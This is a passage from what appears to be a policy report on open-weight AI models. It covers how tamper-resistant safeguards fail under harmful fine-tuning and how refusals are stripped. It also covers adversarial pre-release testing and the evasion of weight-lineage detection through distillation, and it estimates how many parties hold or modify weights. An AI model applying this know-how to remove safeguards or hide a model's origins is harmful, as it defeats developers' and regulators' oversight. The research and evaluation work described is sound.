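Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) examined fifteen defences in *A Few Steps Further* and found two strategies. Some defences try to stop harmful training from making progress, and others let it proceed but make the model lose its general abilities. In both cases the designer has to assume something about the attacker, such as how far the weights will move or how long the training will last. The designer commits to that assumption before release, and the attacker can then train for longer.

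Researchers tested six of the defences on four models with seven or eight billion weights. They put each defended model through the same harmful training at three speeds, for 72 runs in total, and measured harmfulness and general ability during training. In all 72 runs the model ended up more harmful than at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one of the models, at the highest speed, the defended versions finished within 0.013 of the undefended one.

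Two results are more encouraging. One defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and in some runs the model became harmful only as it became less capable, which makes it less useful to an attacker. But the team deliberately varied only the length and speed of the training. A real attacker could also change the data or the method, so the defences would probably do worse in practice.

It is hard to say which defence is best because research teams test them with different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) describes this as a crisis in reproducible and realistic evaluation, and introduces a common test covering 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering.

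Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, accepts that people who have a model's weights will remove its refusals, so he trains the model to give fluent, wrong answers to dangerous chemical and biological questions once they do. The model behaves normally as released. Seven of the eight models he tried met the criteria he had set in advance. After their refusals were removed, between 51% and 90% of those seven models' answers to hazardous requests contained a fatal flaw, which was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in undefended models altered the same way. Asking the same question many times can still recover correct content, more easily from some models than from others.

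As a side effect, this defence would make a copy harder for its holder to judge, which would leave Alder with some influence over it. A toxicologist who removed the refusals for legitimate work would get confident errors with nothing to mark them as wrong, and so would anyone who downloaded her version.

Few developers have adopted tamper-resistant safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), part of the campaigning organisation's comparison of AI companies, recorded none in xAI's Grok 1, Alibaba's Qwen3 family or Z.AI's GLM-4.6. Of these, it counted only GLM-4.6 as a frontier model.

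### Testing the version that others will make

If holders can remove a model's safeguards, a developer learns little about the worst case by testing with them on, so it has to attack its own model before release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. The researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology, using tasks related to creating threats and access to a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using hacking exercises. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below "High", a level of dangerous capability in its safety rules.

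METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method. According to METR (2025), OpenAI said it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, and METR judged that the company had at least partly addressed each of the six most urgent. In one of those six, METR recommended more checks on a biology test that seemed especially important to the final rating. OpenAI still made the decision, but most open releases do not have an outside reviewer that can publish which of its recommendations the company declined.

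In their March 2026 review, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls assessing open models under malicious fine-tuning "currently uncommon in practice".

Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues made a more systematic count in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research organisation RAND in May 2026. They argue that existing evaluations largely assume a closed model and so miss risks specific to open weights. They propose four approaches, which they call proportional evaluation, and checked whether open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026 satisfied them. Only one of the 37 model families satisfied all four, and most satisfied none. Casper is a co-author of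 this paper too, and a developer could reasonably dispute the choice of criteria, but it is harder to dispute that most of these developers published weights without doing what specialists in the subject consider necessary.

### Compared with what

None of this shows that a given release does harm. An attacker who cannot get Heron will use something else, so what matters is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with other models, search engines and books. OpenAI used this argument for gpt-oss. On most of its biology tests, at least one existing open model with no special training scored close to the maliciously trained version of gpt-oss. The company concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

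Supporters of open weights add that closed services are a poor standard of safety. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. NVIDIA gains from the spread of open models because it sells the processors they run on, but other sources support its point. Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers get past models' safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts, though the rate has been falling. Tse and colleagues note that customers who fine-tune a closed model through the developer's service can also override its guardrails, and that thieves could copy the weights.

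A fair comparison is between an open model without its safeguards and a closed model with imperfect ones. The company running a closed model can fix a weakness for all its customers at once, while an open model without refusals stays that way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that attackers may study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so the risks of open and closed models are connected.

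Marginal risk also depends on when someone measures it. If each new open model makes an attacker 10% more capable than the previous one did, and every developer judges that increase acceptable, the attacker is 61% more capable after five releases. Tse and colleagues raise this problem and recommend that developers periodically check whether the cumulative trend has shifted the point at which they should stop releasing. They also say that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with what is already available. Without that comparison, a developer has no basis for saying that its release adds little risk.

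## Estimating how many parties run the weights

The figure of 50,000 holders for Heron was invented. A real developer would struggle to find the true number for its own model, because a copy running on someone's laptop doesn't have to send anything back to the developer. The download figures that companies advertise make "millions of holders" sound like a safe estimate.

The phrase can mislead even when the number is right. Millions of people may have a copy of some open-weight model even if no single model has a million holders. Many others use an open-weight model every day without having a copy, because a company runs it for them.

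### What Hugging Face counts as a download

In August 2026 Alibaba claimed that its open-weight Qwen models had been downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, counted over 3 billion downloads from November 2023 to March 2026 for about 1,500 leading open language models from all the main developers. They counted 154 million Qwen downloads in February 2026. Six months at that rate would come to about 920 million, less than a third of Alibaba's claim.

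Growth could explain some of the gap. Alibaba may also have counted other kinds of model, other websites or other people's derivatives, but Rai does not explain what the company included. Lambert and Brand's own figures have a smaller discrepancy. Their downloads by region add up to 2.04 billion, and the difference may be partly because that series leaves out abnormal spikes in the older data.

A model can consist of dozens of files, so Hugging Face counts downloads by counting requests for certain files, according to its *Models Download Stats*. By default, it uses a small file that holds the model's settings, and it also counts requests that only ask about the file without fetching it. A program that checks every night whether Heron has changed can therefore add 365 downloads a year to Heron's total without copying the weights.

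Automatic requests make up a large part of the traffic. Software developers often set up automatic tests that run after every change to a program, and if the program runs a model, the tests have to load one. *Hugging Face Hub analysis*, a digest of the hub's mid-year figures by The AI Wire (2026), reports that none of the 25 most downloaded models was from 2026 and that thirteen dated from 2022. In an extreme case, a small model that converts sentences into numbers for search engines had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months but only 5,156 likes. Lambert and Brand leave out models of that type, but they warn that tests and bots inflate the figures for small language models too.

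Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs, now also download models. A person who asks an agent to build a search tool may never learn which model it downloaded, so that copy barely counts as chosen by a human.

Other errors push the count down. A company can download Heron once and install it on a thousand servers. Cloud providers keep their own copies, some people use other hubs such as the Chinese site ModelScope, and a file that the student passes to a friend on a memory stick isn't counted anywhere. In a note on why download counts are noisy, yjernite, of Hugging Face's group for research data, also lists virtual machines that keep changing their internet addresses, private networks that hide those addresses, and spam that the hub may or may not have removed.

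To get from downloads to parties, one has to divide by the average number of downloads per party:

parties = downloads ÷ average downloads per party.

If parties average 10 downloads each, 3 billion downloads implies 300 million parties. An average of 100 implies 30 million, and an average of 1,000 implies 3 million. Intuition about how often a person downloads a model doesn't help much in choosing among these, because a few machines can raise the average far above what most parties download. Suppose 99 parties in 100 make five downloads each and the other is a testing system that makes 25,000. The average is then about 255. Using Lambert and Brand's smaller total would cut each estimate by only a third, so the uncertainty about the average matters far more than the dispute about the total.

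### Counting each downloader once a day

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Hugging Face, had better data than the public does. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, they used the company's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped every model with fewer than 200 total downloads. This left 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models, out of 1.88 million on the hub.

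This count is much stricter than the public one. The small search model alone had about 70% as many raw downloads in seven months as Longpre and colleagues counted for the whole hub in five years. The stricter count still doesn't measure how many people download models, since a machine that fetches a model every day adds 365 downloads a year.

For some of their results, Longpre and colleagues also counted a download only if the model was less than a year old, because old models attract a disproportionate number of requests from outdated software that still loads them. vLLM, a program for running models on servers, automatically downloads a tiny model called OPT-125M in its tests, although hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. The filter suits their purpose, which was to see whose models were gaining ground, but it removes too much for counting holders. If the student downloads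 Heron again two years later because she has a new laptop, her download isn't counted, even though she still holds the model.

Much better evidence about individual models exists, but it is private. The ordinary figures that publishers see can count the same user more than once, according to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*. Companies on its most expensive plan can pay extra for a log of every request, with a scrambled code for the user's account or, for people not logged in, their internet address. Alder could use such a log to estimate how many different parties had downloaded Heron from its page. The estimate would miss the hobbyist's version, which has its own page, but it would still be a far better starting point than a public counter. An official who wants to know how many parties hold a particular model could ask its developer for this estimate.

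The number of accounts on the hub helps narrow the upper end of the estimate. Hugging Face had 13 million users in 2025, according to its spring review (Hugging Face, 2026). People can download many models without an account, so the number of parties could be higher. But an average of only ten downloads per party would imply 300 million parties, or 23 for every account, which is very hard to believe.

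### Servers that strangers can reach

Many people run models at home with Ollama, a free program that downloads an open-weight model and runs it with one command. By default, only the computer running Ollama can use the model. If the owner changes one setting, other computers on the internet can use it too, and researchers who scan the internet can then find it.

*Silent Brothers* describes the largest such search. Security researchers at SentinelLABS worked with Censys, a company that scans the internet, and found 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. They saw 36% of these only once. About 23,000 hosts, or 13%, appeared more than a hundred times and accounted for about three quarters of all sightings. Some of the hosts seen once may be home computers already counted under another address, since internet providers often change their customers' addresses.

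In April 2026, the security blogger insecurestack found a similar number online, over 25,000 exposed Ollama servers (*EU's exposed AI infrastructure*). Cisco's security team had found 1,139 with the same query in September 2025. The blogger attributes part of the increase to better detection by the search engine used for both counts, and judging by the earlier SentinelLABS figures, this part could be large.

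Scans are the only evidence here that doesn't depend on a company's own bookkeeping, and every server they find is running. But they find only servers left open to the internet, often by mistake. If one Ollama user in ten exposes a server, 25,000 servers imply 250,000 users, but if only one in a thousand does, they imply 25 million. Scans also find few of the better-run installations, since a hospital hosting a model for its doctors would normally keep it behind a firewall.

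### What the makers of the software report

Ollama claims far more users than anyone could find by scanning. It had 8.9 million monthly active developers in July 2026, twice as many as in January, according to Open Source For You's *Ollama Secures $65M Series B For Local AI Developer Tools* (2026). The company was announcing a new investment round at the time, so it had a strong incentive to give the highest number it could defend.

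Not all of these people hold weights. According to The Next Web's *Ollama raises $65M as its open-model runner hits nearly 9M developers*, Ollama also has a cloud service that uses the same commands to run models too large for the user's own machine. Someone who uses only the cloud service is much like a customer of a closed model. Such statistics may also count each installation as a "developer", in which case a programmer with a laptop, a desktop and a rented server could be counted three times.

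Tunguz (2026), an investor in Ollama, puts its new installations at a million a week in *8.9 Million AI Users*. Active users grew by about 4.5 million in the first half of the year, or roughly 170,000 a week. Even if installations averaged only half a million a week over that time, about two thirds of them did not add a lasting user. They replaced an earlier installation, ran on a temporary machine or belonged to someone who soon stopped using it.

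Ollama's figure also leaves out people who use only competing programs. One competitor, LM Studio, mentions "millions of users around the world" in a job advertisement. Many people have both programs, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

Surveys of developers could get around some of these problems by asking people whether they run models on their own machines. But respondents are usually volunteers who like talking about their tools, and a programmer who tried a local model once in 2024 can truthfully answer yes. These surveys also miss holders who aren't developers, like the translator.

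### Why people start running models and why they stop

A study of r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers, helps explain the turnover. For *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025. They used software to sort the posts by topic, then closely read a selection of the most discussed ones to learn what people meant by openness and why they did or didn't use open models.

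Forum members, too, cared about privacy and independence from suppliers, but they also wanted to experiment and to avoid what they saw as prescriptive censorship in companies' products. But they complained that the software was scattered across many projects and hard to learn, and that closed models were better at some things, such as handling several languages.

Anyone who gives up for these reasons drops out of Ollama's active users but may still have the model on disk. More parties therefore hold weights than run them in a given month, though nobody knows how many more. Active users matter more to the spread of a version, since people are unlikely to copy a file they have forgotten, but a recall would have to cover the forgotten files too.

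The forum had 61,408 different commenters over the period. This is a low minimum estimate of the number of people interested enough to write about running models, since most readers of a forum never comment. The study ends in January 2025, a year and a half before Ollama's announcement. Enthusiasts on an English-language forum also probably differ from office workers whose employer installed a model for them.

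### Users of somebody else's copy

OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to companies that run models, publishes how many tokens of text each model processes. It gave Lambert and Brand the monthly figures for the ten most used open models. Token counts are a good measure of use, because a forgotten file or an idle test system generates none. But they are a poor guide to how many parties hold the weights, because a hosting company needs only one working copy of a model to serve any number of customers.

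A model's downloads and its share of hosted tokens can differ widely. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion weights, in December 2025. By January it had 27% of the tokens in Lambert and Brand's OpenRouter data, without comparably high downloads. The share held by Meta's Llama models fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero in August, meaning that none was left in the top ten. Yet by March 2026 they had 476 million downloads, more than any family except Qwen, and they still ranked first among the model families on the exposed servers that SentinelLABS found. Customers of a hosted service can switch models quickly, whereas people who have a model installed seem slower to change.

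Lambert and Brand conclude that the available measures of usage correlate strongly with downloads and show the same trends. That seems right for their main question of whether Chinese or American models are ahead. But their own examples suggest there are large exceptions when comparing the popularity of individual models.

OpenRouter also shows only a small part of hosted use. Longpre and colleagues decided against using its data because its users and selection of models are limited and its figures are skewed towards models that customers cannot get through another service. Companies that use open models through a large cloud provider or on their own servers mostly don't appear in its data.

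The owner of an exposed Ollama server holds the weights, but strangers can also run the model without asking. SentinelLABS warns that criminals could use these servers to write spam or phishing messages at the owner's expense. A scan that finds 25,000 servers has found at most 25,000 copies, and it doesn't show how many people use them.

### A range for active holders

Ollama's figure of 8.9 million active developers is the best starting point because it is the only one of these numbers meant to count people who currently use such software. The low estimate is about 3 million parties, if only a third of those developers are separate parties with weights on a machine they control and nobody else runs models. The high estimate is about 15 million, if nearly all of them are and about 6 million more parties use other programs or company servers instead of Ollama.

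Two other checks fit this range, but they would also fit 1 million or 30 million holders. With 3 to 15 million holders, between one in 120 and one in 600 would have an exposed Ollama server, which is believable because people have to change a setting themselves to expose one. Lambert and Brand's 3 billion downloads would average 200 to 1,000 per holder, or between one every four days and slightly more than one a day over about 870 days. Ordinary people don't download models that often, but automated systems could raise the average to that level.

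The range therefore depends mainly on the assumption that at least a third of Ollama's active developers are separate parties with their own copies. If most of those counted are temporary machines or cloud customers, the true number could be below a million. An independent audit of how Ollama counts active developers would improve the estimate more than another scan.

The estimate also covers only parties who set up a model deliberately. It leaves out people whose apps came with a model built in, such as the East African farmers in Mozilla's report who use an app to diagnose cassava leaves. These farmers are technically holders because they have a working copy, but the app's maker chose the model. Including such users could raise the total a great deal without adding many people who decide which versions spread.

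### Laptop models and server models

Nearly all of these holders have small models. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. On the servers in the SentinelLABS scans, the most common size was 8 to 14 billion weights, and 72% of the quantized versions used four bits per weight. At that precision, a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 4 gigabytes and one with 14 billion about 7, so both fit on a good laptop. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, would need about 335 gigabytes.

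Compression is letting people run larger models than they could a year earlier. In the summer of 2026, someone compressed a model with 27 billion weights to 3.9 gigabytes, little more than one bit per weight, and it ran on a laptop at about 44 tokens a second, according to the *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026). At the usual four bits per weight, it would need over 13 gigabytes. Compression this severe usually reduces quality somewhat.

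A single laptop-sized model may have hundreds of thousands of holders. Lambert and Brand counted 68 million downloads of the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models by 23 May 2026. Holders in the SentinelLABS scans had three or four models on average. If that is typical, the 200 to 1,000 downloads per holder are spread over about four models, or 50 to 250 downloads for each. OpenAI's model would then have between about 270,000 and 1.4 million holders. This estimate has all the weaknesses of the overall range, and is also uncertain because the ratio of automatic to human requests surely differs from model to model.

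Some model families probably have millions of holders. SentinelLABS found both Llama and Qwen2 models on 40,694 hosts, or 23% of the total. If people with exposed servers choose models the way other holders do, between 700,000 and 3.5 million parties have at least one model from each family.

The same method does not work for frontier-size models. DeepSeek-R1 had 24.8 million downloads by May 2026, which would imply 100,000 to 500,000 holders. Very few people own a machine with 335 gigabytes of fast memory, so most of those requests must have come from sources other than new holders, such as clusters that reload the model, automatic checks, and people who viewed only the settings file.

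Download counts can be misleading, but they give a rough upper limit on how many parties fetched a model from a given page. Tencent's Hy3, a model with 299 billion weights, came out on 2 July 2026 and had 11,800 downloads by 14 July, according to the *Release Report*. So at most about 12,000 parties took it from Tencent's page in its first two weeks, and since one party usually makes many requests, the true number was probably in the low thousands or below. The compressed 27-billion-weight model had 633,000 downloads in the same report, though it may have been available for longer.

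Tens of thousands of parties worldwide probably have a frontier-size model they can run, though the number could be several thousand or somewhat over 100,000. The weakest assumption behind this estimate is that automatic requests and idle curiosity account for most downloads of the largest models, but nobody has measured their share.

Hosting companies and large firms make up much of this smaller group, and most of them can be identified and located. The larger group is mostly individuals with laptops. The smaller group can still include dangerous parties, since a state agency or a criminal organisation can also rent or buy servers.

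### What the numbers do to the argument

If each holder has the earlier illustrative 1 in 10,000 chance of publishing a particular unwanted derivative, about 27 of a model's 270,000 holders would publish it. With 30,000 holders, which is plausible for the most popular frontier-size models, the chance that at least one publishes it is 95%. With 5,000 holders, the chance is 39%.

Most published models are far below that. According to The AI Wire, 85.6% of the 2.96 million models on Hugging Face have been downloaded fewer than 200 times. With 200 holders, the chance that someone produces the unwanted derivative would be 2%, although a rarely downloaded model can still be derived from a popular one and carry its traits.

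For popular models, tens of thousands of holders, rather than millions, are enough to support the argument that at least one will do almost any given thing. The exact number matters more for large, less popular models, where a developer or an agency could in principle identify most of the holders. Whether a particular derivative appears also depends on how many holders modify the model rather than just run it, and that share may be very small.

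## Estimating who modifies the weights and tracing descendants

Running an open-weight model leaves almost no public trace, but uploading a modified version creates a hub page with a name, a date and usually some labels. Researchers have used these pages to draw family trees covering nearly two million models. The trees are the best evidence on who shapes derivatives, but they depend on what uploaders recorded, and the gaps are large enough to affect any count of modifiers.

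### From labels to a family tree

When the translator uploads her adapter to Hugging Face, she can enter Heron in the base model field. The hub turns her entry into a tag that gives the parent and the kind of derivative. To build the family tree, a researcher downloads the list of public models, reads each model's tags and draws a link from every listed parent to its child. The researcher then follows the links back to a model with no listed parent and treats it as the root of the family.

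Laufer and colleagues traced descent among the 1.86 million models Hugging Face listed in the summer of 2025. Most families were broad and shallow, with many derivatives made directly from one popular model, though a few lines ran to nearly 40 generations. The ten largest families grew slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off.

Their data contain 191,072 fine-tune links. In 40,922 of these the parent was itself a fine-tune, and in 10,965 the grandparent was one too. So about 79% of recorded fine-tunes were made from a model that is not itself recorded as a fine-tune. Some of the other 21% also start from a developer's own release, because developers often publish a raw model together with a chat version fine-tuned from it. Most people who fine-tune a model therefore seem to start close to the developer's own release. IBM's Granite family, where nearly all the descendants came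 through two fine-tunes, is deeper than usual.

### Resemblance between relatives

To measure heredity, Laufer and colleagues treated a model's labels as roughly equivalent to DNA. They turned each model's labels into a list of numbers, one per term, with rarer terms counting more. A term that appears on 1% of models counts 50 times as much as one that appears on half of them. The similarity of two models is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if they use the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if they share no terms.

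Members of a family resembled each other much more than random pairs of models did, and models one generation apart were more alike than models two generations apart. This meets Lewontin's condition that offspring resemble their parents, at least for labels. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which random copying errors wouldn't produce. If each child kept any given label with a probability of 90% and otherwise changed it at random, a child would agree with its parent on 90% of labels and with a sibling on only about 81%. The greater resemblance between siblings suggests that children of the same model tend to change in the same direction.

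The team found the same general pattern when it repeated the analysis with two other measures of similarity, and with the text of the model cards (the descriptions on the models' pages) in place of the labels. None of these measures uses the weights. If two people fine-tune Heron with the same program, the program may give both models identical labels, even if one drafts contracts and the other writes poems.

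### Which way the labels drift

For each pair of licences, Laufer and colleagues counted how often a child model swapped the first for the second and how often it did the reverse. They called the more common direction a drift. They then looked for the ordering of the 20 most common licences in which the most drifts ran from earlier to later. They reasoned that if the changes had no overall direction, no ordering could fit much more than half of the drifts. The best ordering fitted 94% of the 140 drifts and 84% of all the individual changes.

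About 15% of children had a different licence from their parent. The early part of the ordering is mostly custom licences written by companies, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, and licences that restrict certain uses. Children of Gemma models that changed licence moved most often to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have none of Gemma's restrictions on use. Models also moved from licences that prohibit commercial use to ones that allow it. These changes may sometimes breach the parent's terms, and Laufer and colleagues conclude that the appeal of openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement.

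That is plausible, but carelessness would produce the same data. An uploader may pick a familiar licence from a menu without reading the parent model's. If a fine-tuning program fills in the licence by default, one programmer's decision could account for thousands of licence changes.

A base model often lists many languages, while its fine-tunes list only one or a few, usually including English. Laufer and colleagues found no comparable shift towards Chinese, despite the growing number of Chinese models. But these labels are uploaders' claims about which languages a model supports, so a fine-tune of Heron labelled "English" may still write passable Portuguese.

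A child model's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, a loss of some 5,000 characters, and about 30% of derivatives' cards contain wording such as "automatically generated". This affects whether people can see the traits that matter before they copy a model. The further a derivative is from the developer, the less its page is likely to reveal, and some of what remains was written by a program with no information about how the model behaves.

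The task label, which records what a model is for, changes in 23% of cases, and 95% of the changes fit a single ordering. It starts with models that turn raw text or speech into a form other software can use. Translation and text generation come later, followed by classification. Laufer and colleagues hypothesize that this order repeats the usual stages of building an AI system.

### A few founders

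In biology, a founder effect occurs when a few individuals start a new population and their unusual traits, useful or not, become common among the descendants. Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, looked for this effect in the same Hugging Face data by following one trait, the ability to handle images as well as text, which he identified from the task labels.

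Vision remained rare in the main families of open language models until late 2024 and then spread quickly. Little of this spread came from people gradually converting text models, since only 50 of 22,928 fine-tunes of text models (about 0.2%) had vision. Of the 1,063 fine-tunes with vision in the sample, 94.5% came from a parent that already had it.

The top three parent models produced 48.9% of the fine-tunes that passed vision from parent to child, and one of them, a document-reading model called Donut, produced 28.2%. A few parents dominated at first, but the choice of parents later became more varied. These percentages imply a total of about 1,480 links, more than the 1,063 above, so they must come from a somewhat different sample.

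Cebrian's founders are heavily reused parent models, which need not be early descendants of a single base model. Granite is a clearer example of early descendants shaping a family, since two early fine-tunes became the ancestors of almost all of it. An undocumented flaw in either one could be passed down to models three generations later, whose users might never have heard of the fine-tune's maker.

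It is unclear how far the vision result applies to other traits. Vision usually requires an extra component that turns images into numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't add one. Fine-tuning does change tone, factual knowledge and refusals, so a founder should have less influence on those traits. The labels are also noisy. Only 65.9% of fine-tunes of vision models have a vision label, although fine-tuning rarely removes the ability to process images. Many of the rest can probably still process images but have a different label.

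### Whose models people download

In a family tree, a rarely used derivative counts as much as a popular one. Longpre and colleagues instead weighted models by downloads. They found that models from unaffiliated users, meaning individual accounts rather than organisations, rose from 17% of downloads up to 2022 to 39% in 2025, while models from companies fell from 69% to 37%. Most of the change had happened by 2023, when hobbyists were adapting the image generator Stable Diffusion to particular artistic styles, so it is weaker evidence about language models like Heron.

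Two personal accounts, Bingsu and lllyasviel, together had 10% of all downloads since 2020, about a quarter of the unaffiliated total, so a larger share for individuals doesn't necessarily mean that many individuals are involved. These figures count only downloads in a model's first year.

American developers had over 60% of downloads before late 2022. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, they had 15.8% of downloads and Chinese developers had 17.1%. The comparison over time may be inexact, because the study's historical chart credits downloads of a derivative to the developer of its base model, while its ranking for the latest year apparently doesn't. Longpre and colleagues withheld individuals' countries to protect their privacy, so an American hobbyist's models don't count as American. Unaffiliated users and international online groups together had 57.6% of the latest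 year's downloads. A government that wants to regulate derivatives therefore can't tell from these figures how many of their makers live under its laws.

Among the most downloaded models, quantized models rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025, while merged models fell from 3.8% to 1.3%. Much of the recent growth therefore comes from people who make a model easier to run without meaning to change what it does.

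### Missing parents and extra children

If the hobbyist in Brazil leaves the base-model field empty, his compressed version of Heron appears as the root of a new family, with neither Alder nor the translator among its ancestors. Missing parent labels are common. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, cite a count in which over 60% of models on Hugging Face named no parent, and they note that nobody verifies the parents that uploaders do name. Some of the models without a named parent have none, because their developers trained them from scratch. Cebrian found that about 60% of vision models had no recorded parent, and he warns that missing labels probably inflate this number.

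*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) combined the hub's base-model field with the settings file that comes with many models, and extracted a possible parent for 93.46% of its dataset. The extracted names are unchecked, and a settings file may contain only the name of a folder on somebody's computer. The result shows that the base-model field alone leaves out a lot of recoverable information, but not that 93% of language models are derivatives.

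Uploaders can also name the wrong parent. In June 2024 a project called Llama3-V turned out to be largely a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. An uploader might hide a parent to avoid its licence terms or take credit for its abilities, or falsely claim a famous one to attract downloads.

Repackaging inflates the number of descendants. Granite has eighteen direct children, but only five if quantizations are excluded. Lambert and Brand exclude copies in GGUF and MLX, two formats for running models on home computers, because people upload so many of them for small, popular models. That makes sense for measuring how much people adapt a model, but a count of the ways it reaches laptops should include these copies.

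The raw number of links is not a good count of derivatives either. Cebrian's dataset has 3.02 million links among 1.86 million models. If 60% of the models name no parent, the others would have about four parents each on average, and models merged from several parents are too rare to explain that. Some links may appear twice, once for the parent and once for the child.

Private derivatives are missing altogether. A bank that fine-tunes Heron on its own letters has no reason to publish the result. If employees use the model every day, it may matter more than a thousand public derivatives that nobody downloads, but it can't have descendants unless someone shares it.

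### Reading parentage from the weights

Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a derivative's weights stay close to its parent's. Two models trained separately from random starting points have unrelated weights, even if they have the same design and similar abilities. Comparing weights can therefore reveal a parent that the uploader didn't name.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool compares two models by sampling weights from the same positions in each, which takes 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the 15 gigabytes of a typical seven-billion-weight model. It compares the sampled weights directly, along with broader patterns such as how much the weights vary from layer to layer. A four-bit copy of one Mistral model had a similarity score of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

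The tool can also estimate the proportions in which a merge combined its parents. Suppose a weight is 0.20 in one parent and 0.50 in the other. If it is 0.29 in the merged model, the merge took 70% from the first and 30% from the second, since 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.29. The tool finds the proportions that best fit about half a million sampled weights. For one merge with a published recipe, its estimates were within 0.011 of the true proportions. This works only if the true parents are among the candidate models.

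A test of 15 real models, each compared with eight possible parents, identified all 13 true links and wrongly linked none of the 107 unrelated pairs. With so few pairs, the actual false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%.

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, use behaviour as well. They subtract the child's weights from the parent's to build a third model that represents what fine-tuning changed. They then ask all three models the same questions and check whether the child's answers and the third model's together account for the parent's. On several families of language models, this method detected 97% to 99% of true links and wrongly accepted 1% to 3% of false ones.

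Rates like these are good enough to settle a dispute over whether one named model descends from another, but not to search a whole hub. Suppose 1,000 of 2.9 million models descend from Heron, and a test detects 98% of true descendants and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It would flag 980 real descendants and about 58,000 unrelated models, so fewer than 2% of the flagged models would be real descendants. If a first check of size and design cut the list to 20,000 candidates without losing any real descendants, the test would still flag the same 980 but only 380 unrelated models, raising the share of real descendants to 72%.

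The signal also weakens with each generation. In tests on small image classifiers, Shang and colleagues measured an average similarity of about 0.85 between parent and child, 0.55 for a grandparent and 0.4 for a great-grandparent, against 0.2 or less for unrelated models. Someone can also evade the weight comparison through distillation, which means training a new model on the old one's answers. No weights pass between the models, so Bin Adil and Aamir don't claim to detect it. Shang and colleagues detected 76% of cases in which a distilled image classifier kept a good part of the original's accuracy, but only 36% when it imitated the original poorly.

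These methods could support a ruling in a case like Huawei's. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that it had derived its model from Alibaba's, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir no neutral party could rerun the analysis.

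### How many accounts make derivatives

None of these studies counts the accounts that make derivatives, so an estimate has to start from the number of models. Hugging Face had about 2.9 million models in July 2026. If 40% name a parent, nearly 1.2 million are declared derivatives, and many of the rest are probably undeclared derivatives. A reasonable range for the total number of derivatives is one to two million.

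The number of accounts depends on how many derivatives each one uploads. If 99 out of every 100 accounts upload three derivatives each and the other, a repackager, uploads 1,000, the average is about 13. If the average is between 5 and 20, one to two million derivatives would come from 50,000 to 400,000 accounts, or at most about 3% of the 13 million accounts that Hugging Face reported for 2025. The average is a guess, but Hugging Face could calculate the true average in a few hours.

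The earlier estimate of 3 to 15 million active holders implies that between one in 300 and one in eight has published a derivative. About one in fifty seems most likely. The comparison is rough because the publishing accounts have accumulated over years, while the holders are only those active now. The count of accounts also leaves out people who modify models privately.

Most derivatives attract little interest. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected data on 2.67 million models in February 2026. Of the 967,002 that were at least 180 days old and at least 300 megabytes in size, only 66,909 (6.9%) had two or more likes. Uploaders can like their own models, so a second like suggests that at least one other person noticed the model. The size limit removes many adapters, and plenty of people use models without liking them, so the share of derivatives that others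 use could be well above 7%.

Downloads give a higher but less reliable figure. About 45% of the models in Longpre and colleagues' data had at least 200 downloads, while The AI Wire's digest put the share at only 14% for 2026, perhaps because it covered a different period. Automatic requests and the uploader's own downloads affect both figures.

If 7% of one to two million derivatives have users other than their uploader, that is 70,000 to 140,000 models. Successful uploaders tend to have several such models, so the total may come from only 15,000 to 70,000 accounts. Apart from the developers, only these uploaders make choices that affect other people, and they are probably less than 1% of all holders.

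The small number of modifiers weakens the argument that somebody will make any given derivative, but only if holders who don't already modify the model have no chance of making it. Suppose 2% of a popular model's 270,000 holders modify it, and each of these 5,400 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of publishing a particular unwanted version. The chance that the version appears is then 42%, whereas it would be nearly certain to appear if all 270,000 holders had the same chance. But holders who only run the model can easily start modifying it. One who badly wants a version that doesn't exist can learn to make it or pay someone who knows how.

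### Choice in each copy, drift in the whole

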